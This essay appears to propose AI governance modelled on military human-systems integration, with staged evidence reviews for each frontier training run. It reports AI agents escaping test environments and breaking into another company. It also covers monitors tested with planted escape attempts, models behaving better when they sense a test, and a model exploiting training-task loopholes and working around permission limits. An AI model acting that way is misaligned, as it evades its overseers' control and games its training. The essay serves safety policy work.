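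OpenAI also proposes that a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time. This suits AI better than requiring a signature for every experiment, because a company may run more experiments than a senior manager can read about. The run would also stay paused until someone justified restarting it, whereas under MANPRINT a program with serious problems went ahead unless the deciding official acted on an objection.

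The same proposals would hold the managers in charge of a run accountable for its safety case and incident response in their performance reviews. Military managers had little such reason to care about human factors. But a manager whose pay depends on incidents may prefer not to hear about them. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) cites advice from Sidney Dekker, a pilot and safety researcher, that a company's process for dealing with accidents and risky acts should not interfere with performance reviews. A company could reconcile the two ideas by judging managers on their evidence and how quickly they respond to incidents, not on how many incidents their teams report.

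### A substitute for the buyer

The Army could influence a design through its contracts, but a frontier model usually has no buyer until it is finished. Customers can still ask how the developer trained it. If many large customers asked for the same evidence, they might influence the next model, but a single hospital or ministry probably could not.

A licensing requirement would cover more developers. A law could forbid training runs above a computing threshold until the developer has filed its safety evidence. Like the EU's duty to notify, the requirement could start during planning. It would also cover research models that a company never intends to release, like most of those that escaped in July.

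Computing power is a crude sign of danger, though. A company could plan a training run just below the threshold or train in a country without the rule, and better methods could produce the same abilities with less of it. A regulator would also need other triggers, such as giving a capable model tools or running thousands of copies of it together.

### Protected staff and computing power

The National Research Council found that methods for estimating how much HSI work a program needs were largely improvised, and that specialists often insisted on a complete analysis. It advised specialists to concentrate on likely and serious risks, partly because program managers respect a realistic budget. It also wanted at least one HSI specialist on every product team whose work raises human issues.

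The Comanche's spending on MANPRINT is no guide to the right share for AI, but a company can protect any share more easily if it sets it aside before the training run begins. A cluster of 20,000 chips that trains for 90 days provides 1.8 million chip-days. Reserving another 5% would give safety staff 90,000 chip-days, or the whole cluster for four and a half days. Managers would then know how much compute they were giving up, and safety staff could check whether they had received it. OpenAI published no such schedule for its Superalignment team. A reserve could still fail if the company relabelled ordinary debugging as safety research.

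Companies often find resources for safety only after something has gone wrong. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had shifted resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment.

Safety staff also need secure jobs. Any law that brings outside assessors into a company should protect the employees who talk to them, which California's law does not do.

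### Measures that go out of date

The Navy could check a destroyer's crew size by counting berths, but comparable measures for AI are often unreliable. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described a model the company had trained to work on long tasks. When staff used it in a limited trial, they saw new kinds of failure that existing tests had missed. Tarre's *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (2026) reported that the model's persistence helped it solve hard problems but also gave it more chances to do things nobody wanted.

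A requirement should measure the safeguards as well as the model. Staff can test a monitor by planting escape attempts and counting how many it catches. If it catches all 300, a common rule of thumb (3 divided by the number of trials) puts its miss rate below 1% with about 95% confidence. That estimate applies only to attempts like the planted ones. With thousands of agents working at once, a monitor with a miss rate below 1% could still miss many attempts.

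### Independent review when AI does part of the research

Some of the Army laboratory staff who assessed programs had also advised them. AI companies have a further problem because they use models to generate training data and grade other models' answers, so a flaw in one model can affect the next. A reviewer who examines only the new model may not find the flaw's source. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's guidelines would require a company to be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model so that it can remove the effects.

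A model is a poor independent reviewer of its successor if both were trained on much the same data. Companies need AI reviewers, though, because people cannot read everything that thousands of agents write. An outside assessor could use a monitor from another developer and have people check a random sample of its decisions. This would help, but models from different companies may still share some blind spots.

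Advance notice can also make a review less reliable. Dobbe warns that people and organisations may change their behaviour when they expect an audit, and UK AISI's experiments suggest that models may behave better when there are signs that they are being tested.

### What supporters and opponents of a mandate want

System safety is a school of engineering whose best-known theorist, Nancy Leveson, treats safety as a property of a whole system, including its users, managers and regulators. Dobbe (2025), who belongs to this school, applies that view to general-purpose AI in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* and objects to the habit of adding filters and feedback training after a model is finished.

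On this view, making every part of a system reliable is neither necessary nor sufficient to make the system safe. An accurate facial recognition system can help an official persecute people. Pilots can fly safely even when a weather forecast is wrong, because they receive new measurements and train for sudden changes. Dobbe wants engineers to identify hazards in the setting where people will use a system, then work back to what each part must do. Engineers would continue this work while the system is in use, because safety measures tend to weaken when managers are under pressure to cut costs.

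The July escape supports Dobbe's main point, because a test of the model alone would not have examined the package service through which the agents escaped. His claim that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron is harder to accept. If a flight can be safe with an unreliable forecast, a general-purpose model could presumably be safe inside a system designed well for one job. But the developer does not know every job the model will be used for, so its duties would have to connect with duties on the companies that build products around the model.

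In *A systems engineering lifecycle approach to responsible AI*, Assaad and Hepworth (2025) offer a simpler scheme for military AI. At each of four stages (plan, design, develop and deploy), a team reviews the law, considers training and human-system integration, and updates its risk assessment. They apply the scheme to an imaginary system that advises a commander and does nothing if the commander makes no decision. Repeating the steps is useful because a risk assessment from the planning stage will soon be out of date. But for the first three stages, they list analyses and demonstrations to complete without saying which results should stop the work, so a program could complete them all and still carry a serious hazard into the next stage.

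A mandate could also require the wrong methods. Cummings, a human factors researcher, argues in *Revising human-systems engineering principles for embedded AI applications* (2023) that human systems integration has to change for AI. Engineers who overestimate an AI system may leave a person too little time or information to take over. In the 2018 Uber crash that killed a pedestrian, the designers had chosen not to alert the safety driver when the car's vision system was performing poorly, and the car could not detect that the driver was distracted.

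Cummings lists 14 new questions for the requirements stage, including when the AI is likely to fail and whether people can help detect attacks on it. Developers' tests usually come first and operational tests later, but this order does not suit software that changes constantly. Cummings therefore wants routine testing after release whenever the software undergoes a "meaningful" change, but says researchers still need to define the term. The article is mostly about AI inside vehicles and weapons, and today's frontier models handle unfamiliar inputs much better than the narrow systems it describes. Its argument about testing has become more relevant, because companies now update models while millions of people are using them.

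Some people would rather leave the rules to companies because they worry that a mandate would produce paperwork, fix immature tests in law or slow careful developers while others catch up. Anthropic made a version of the last argument when it dropped its promise to pause. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says competition drives progress and prevents a concentration of power. An expensive licence could help the largest companies by keeping smaller ones out.

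Supporters of a mandate also have reason to worry about paperwork. Dobbe cites Dekker's finding that checklists and stricter procedures are not enough to make a system safe and can even make it less safe. The worry about early standards is a reasonable argument against fixing test scores in law, but the law could still require tests.

Company rules are quicker to change. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its outdated safety rules, but this was after its agents had broken into another company. By 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and his co-founder Greg Brockman had called for shared safety standards and limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes this as an agreement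 among AI companies to put safeguards in place before each step up. A shared rule would ease some of the worry about losing speed, since rivals would have to slow down too.

### The incremental commitment model

The National Research Council proposed the incremental commitment model for systems that must be dependable even though their requirements keep changing. A project receives more money and staff only as it produces evidence to justify them. The committee compared this to poker, where players decide after each round whether to add to the pot. Slides from the USC Center for Systems and Software Engineering (2009) contrast this approach with roulette, where a gambler bets everything on one number, much as a project might commit to a single value for a key performance parameter.

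| Review | What it allows | Evidence due |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | A first study of needs and options | A plan with its scope, schedule and resources, perhaps one page long |
| Valuation | A study of whether the project is worth the investment | Results so far and a plan for the next phase |
| Architecture | Detailed design | Evidence that at least one combination of requirements, design and plans would work |
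| Development | Building the system | Fuller evidence for the chosen design |
| Operations | Production and use | Evidence that the staff, training, facilities and budgets are ready |

At the development review, the developer has to show that the design would meet its requirements, stay within budget and schedule, and satisfy everyone whose cooperation the project needs. The developer supports these claims with prototypes, simulations and analyses, which independent experts check. *Applying the Incremental Commitment Model to Brownfield System Development*, a paper on using the model to update old systems, contrasts this evidence with the PowerPoint charts that reviewers might otherwise see.

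If evidence is missing, the developer has to record the gap as a risk and plan how to deal with it. This is stricter than MANPRINT's 1986 procedure, which required only a written reason. Reviewers look for further gaps and report them early enough for the developer to respond.

The people committing the resources then have four choices. If the remaining risk is negligible, the project can skip work it no longer needs. If the risk is acceptable, the project proceeds. If the risk is too high but the developer can reduce it, the project repeats earlier work. Otherwise, the project changes scope or stops. OpenAI took the third option with its long-horizon model in July. It paused access, built new tests from the failures staff had seen, improved the model's alignment and then restored limited use.

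A serious weakness of the model for AI is that it relies on people refusing to commit their own resources to a bad project. The committee counts the public among those whose needs a system should satisfy, but the public has no money in an AI training run to withhold. The investors and executives who have money in it may accept a risk that falls mostly on other people. A regulator would have to represent the public at the review.

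### Whether it suits work that takes weeks

The incremental commitment model partly addresses the common objection that milestone reviews belong in slow hardware projects, where a program can wait months for a decision. The committee adapted the model's main reviews from AT&T's procedure for reviewing system designs, and let the amount of evidence depend on the risk. A small project might go straight from exploration to development.

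The committee also considered systems that must change quickly and still be safe. It suggested that one team build the current version and, except in emergencies, accept only changes its designers had anticipated. A second team would handle new demands and revise the plans for the next version, while specialists tested the current one throughout. An AI company could similarly freeze the safeguards for a training run, add new findings to the requirements for the next run, and test saved copies of the model while training continues. With this arrangement, the reviews need not interrupt much of the work.

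Rapid change and serious risk are harder to manage together than separately. Slides from the USC Center for Systems and Software Engineering (2008) describe a special case for fast-moving web services that allows requirements to change by 1% to 30% a month, but only where the consequences of failure are low to medium. The National Research Council explained that fast "agile" methods often leave a fault for the next version to correct, which is unacceptable if the fault could kill someone. A frontier model changes about as fast as a web service and may do much more damage.

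The evidence for the model is also thin. The committee looked at 20 award-winning software projects from 2002 to 2005 and found that 14 developed requirements and solutions together, 12 let risk determine the work, and 14 grew in stages. It did not compare them with failed projects, which might have used the same methods. The committee itself classified one of the winners, the Army's artillery software AFATDS, as generally not following the principles. It also cited more than 50 web-service projects at the University of Southern California and reported that 92% delivered satisfactory systems on time. None of this shows that the model prevents accidents, or that it would work on a project as fast and dangerous as frontier AI.

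The objection is therefore wrong about milestones in general, but nobody has yet shown that this kind of review can keep up with AI. Companies may also copy the diagram and leave out the difficult parts. Boehm, whose "spiral" method the committee built on, was already warning in 2000 about "hazardous spiral look-alike" processes.

### A requirement for one training run

A law could apply to any training run above a set amount of computing, whether or not the developer plans to release the model. The developer would have to appoint a safety officer who can stop the run, and a regulator would choose an outside assessor. No stage could start or continue without the evidence below.

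| Stage | Evidence | Who decides | If the evidence falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Expected abilities and hazards; data to filter; how the design affects monitoring | Safety officer; regulator has 10 working days to object | The run gets no computing time |
| Pre-training | Checks of the filter and containment; tests of saved copies at set points | Safety officer | The run pauses or returns to a saved copy |
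| Post-training | Sample of training tasks checked for loopholes; monitor's results on planted misbehaviour | Safety officer and assessor, each with a veto | The company repairs the tasks and repeats the training |
| Internal use | Behaviour tests; limits on users and tools; names of people who will answer alerts | Safety officer and assessor, each with a veto | Fewer users or tools, or more training |
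| Release | Results of internal use; tests of the public safeguards | Regulator, advised by the assessor | A delay or a narrower release |
| Operation | Incident reports; new tests after any change on an agreed list | Safety officer; regulator can overrule | The company restricts, replaces or withdraws the model |

Suppose the company wants a model for long programming projects. It plans 60 days of pre-training, 40 of post-training and 30 of internal use. During planning, its engineers propose an architecture that can do more reasoning without writing it down. The safety officer asks them to train two small models, one with each architecture, and compare how much misbehaviour a monitor catches in each. The monitor catches much less in the new one, so the company keeps its older architecture. If it had made this decision after pre-training, it would have had to start again.

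A fifth of the way through pre-training, the staff find more knowledge of dangerous biology in a saved copy of the model than they expected. They discover a batch of papers that the filter missed, go back to a copy saved before the model was trained on that batch, and lose six days.

Before post-training, the assessor picks 200 of the 5,000 training tasks at random and finds loopholes in six. At that rate, about 150 tasks have loopholes (5,000 × 6 ÷ 200). The company searches the rest and repairs what it finds. The search misses some loopholes, and the model learns to exploit one of them. The company has to repeat part of the training, which takes another eight days.

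For internal use, the assessor asks whether the system can handle abnormal workloads as well as normal ones. The question comes from *Evidence Evaluation Framework*, a list for reviewers using a later version of the incremental commitment model. Two people answer the company's alerts at night, and a drill shows that they cannot deal with 20 at once, so the company makes the work pause automatically when alerts go unanswered. Fifty employees then try the model, which works around a limit on its permissions. The company withdraws the model, adds a test based on the failure and trains it further before trying again.

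Before release, the company and the regulator agree on a list of later changes that will require new tests, including new tools, longer periods of unsupervised work and any further reward training. The list will not be perfect, but it defines "meaningful change" in a way both sides can check.

The planning review can take place while engineers prepare the computers. If the later reviews take 5, 7 and 14 days, they add 26 days, or 20%, to a 130-day schedule. The six- and eight-day repeats bring the delay to 40 days, and the second round of internal testing would add more. A company would find this delay hard to accept if its rivals did not have to follow the same rule.

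### How it would cope with four old failures

Human factors specialists often arrived after the Army had settled a design. Under this requirement, the first evidence is due before the training run gets any computing time, while the company can still change the architecture or the data. A company could still make important choices in smaller experiments and treat the planning review as a formality, so the law would have to let the regulator ask for the results of those experiments and the alternatives the company rejected.

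Managers of the Navy's LHA(R) postponed HSI because nobody had defined "early". The hypothetical law sets the points at which evidence is due, and work stops if that evidence is missing. Some discretion is unavoidable because someone has to judge whether a gap is serious. If the safety officer accepts a plan instead of evidence, the law could require the company to close the gap before the next stage. Otherwise the same gap could stay open through every review, as some of MANPRINT's "major issues" could.

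Leaving a safety requirement out of contracts matters less when the law imposes it. But AI companies buy data and training tasks from suppliers, who may not know what the model will be able to do. Dobbe reports that Leveson attributes many of the worst software problems to outsourcing, which separates programmers from the people who understand how a system will work in practice. The developer would need to put the safety requirements in its suppliers' contracts and let the assessor inspect the suppliers' work.

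The requirement's greatest weakness is that companies could meet its targets without achieving their purpose. If the law allowed loopholes in no more than 1% of training tasks, a company could comply by adding thousands of easy tasks without loopholes, and repair nothing. The Navy did something similar when it lengthened the official working week, which reduced the crews it said its ships needed. Letting the assessor choose the sample and concentrate on risky tasks would make this harder. The safety officer should also be able to reject a model that passes every test. However, that freedom may also let the officer approve a model that should have failed, so the regulator would need to read the reasons for both kinds of decision.
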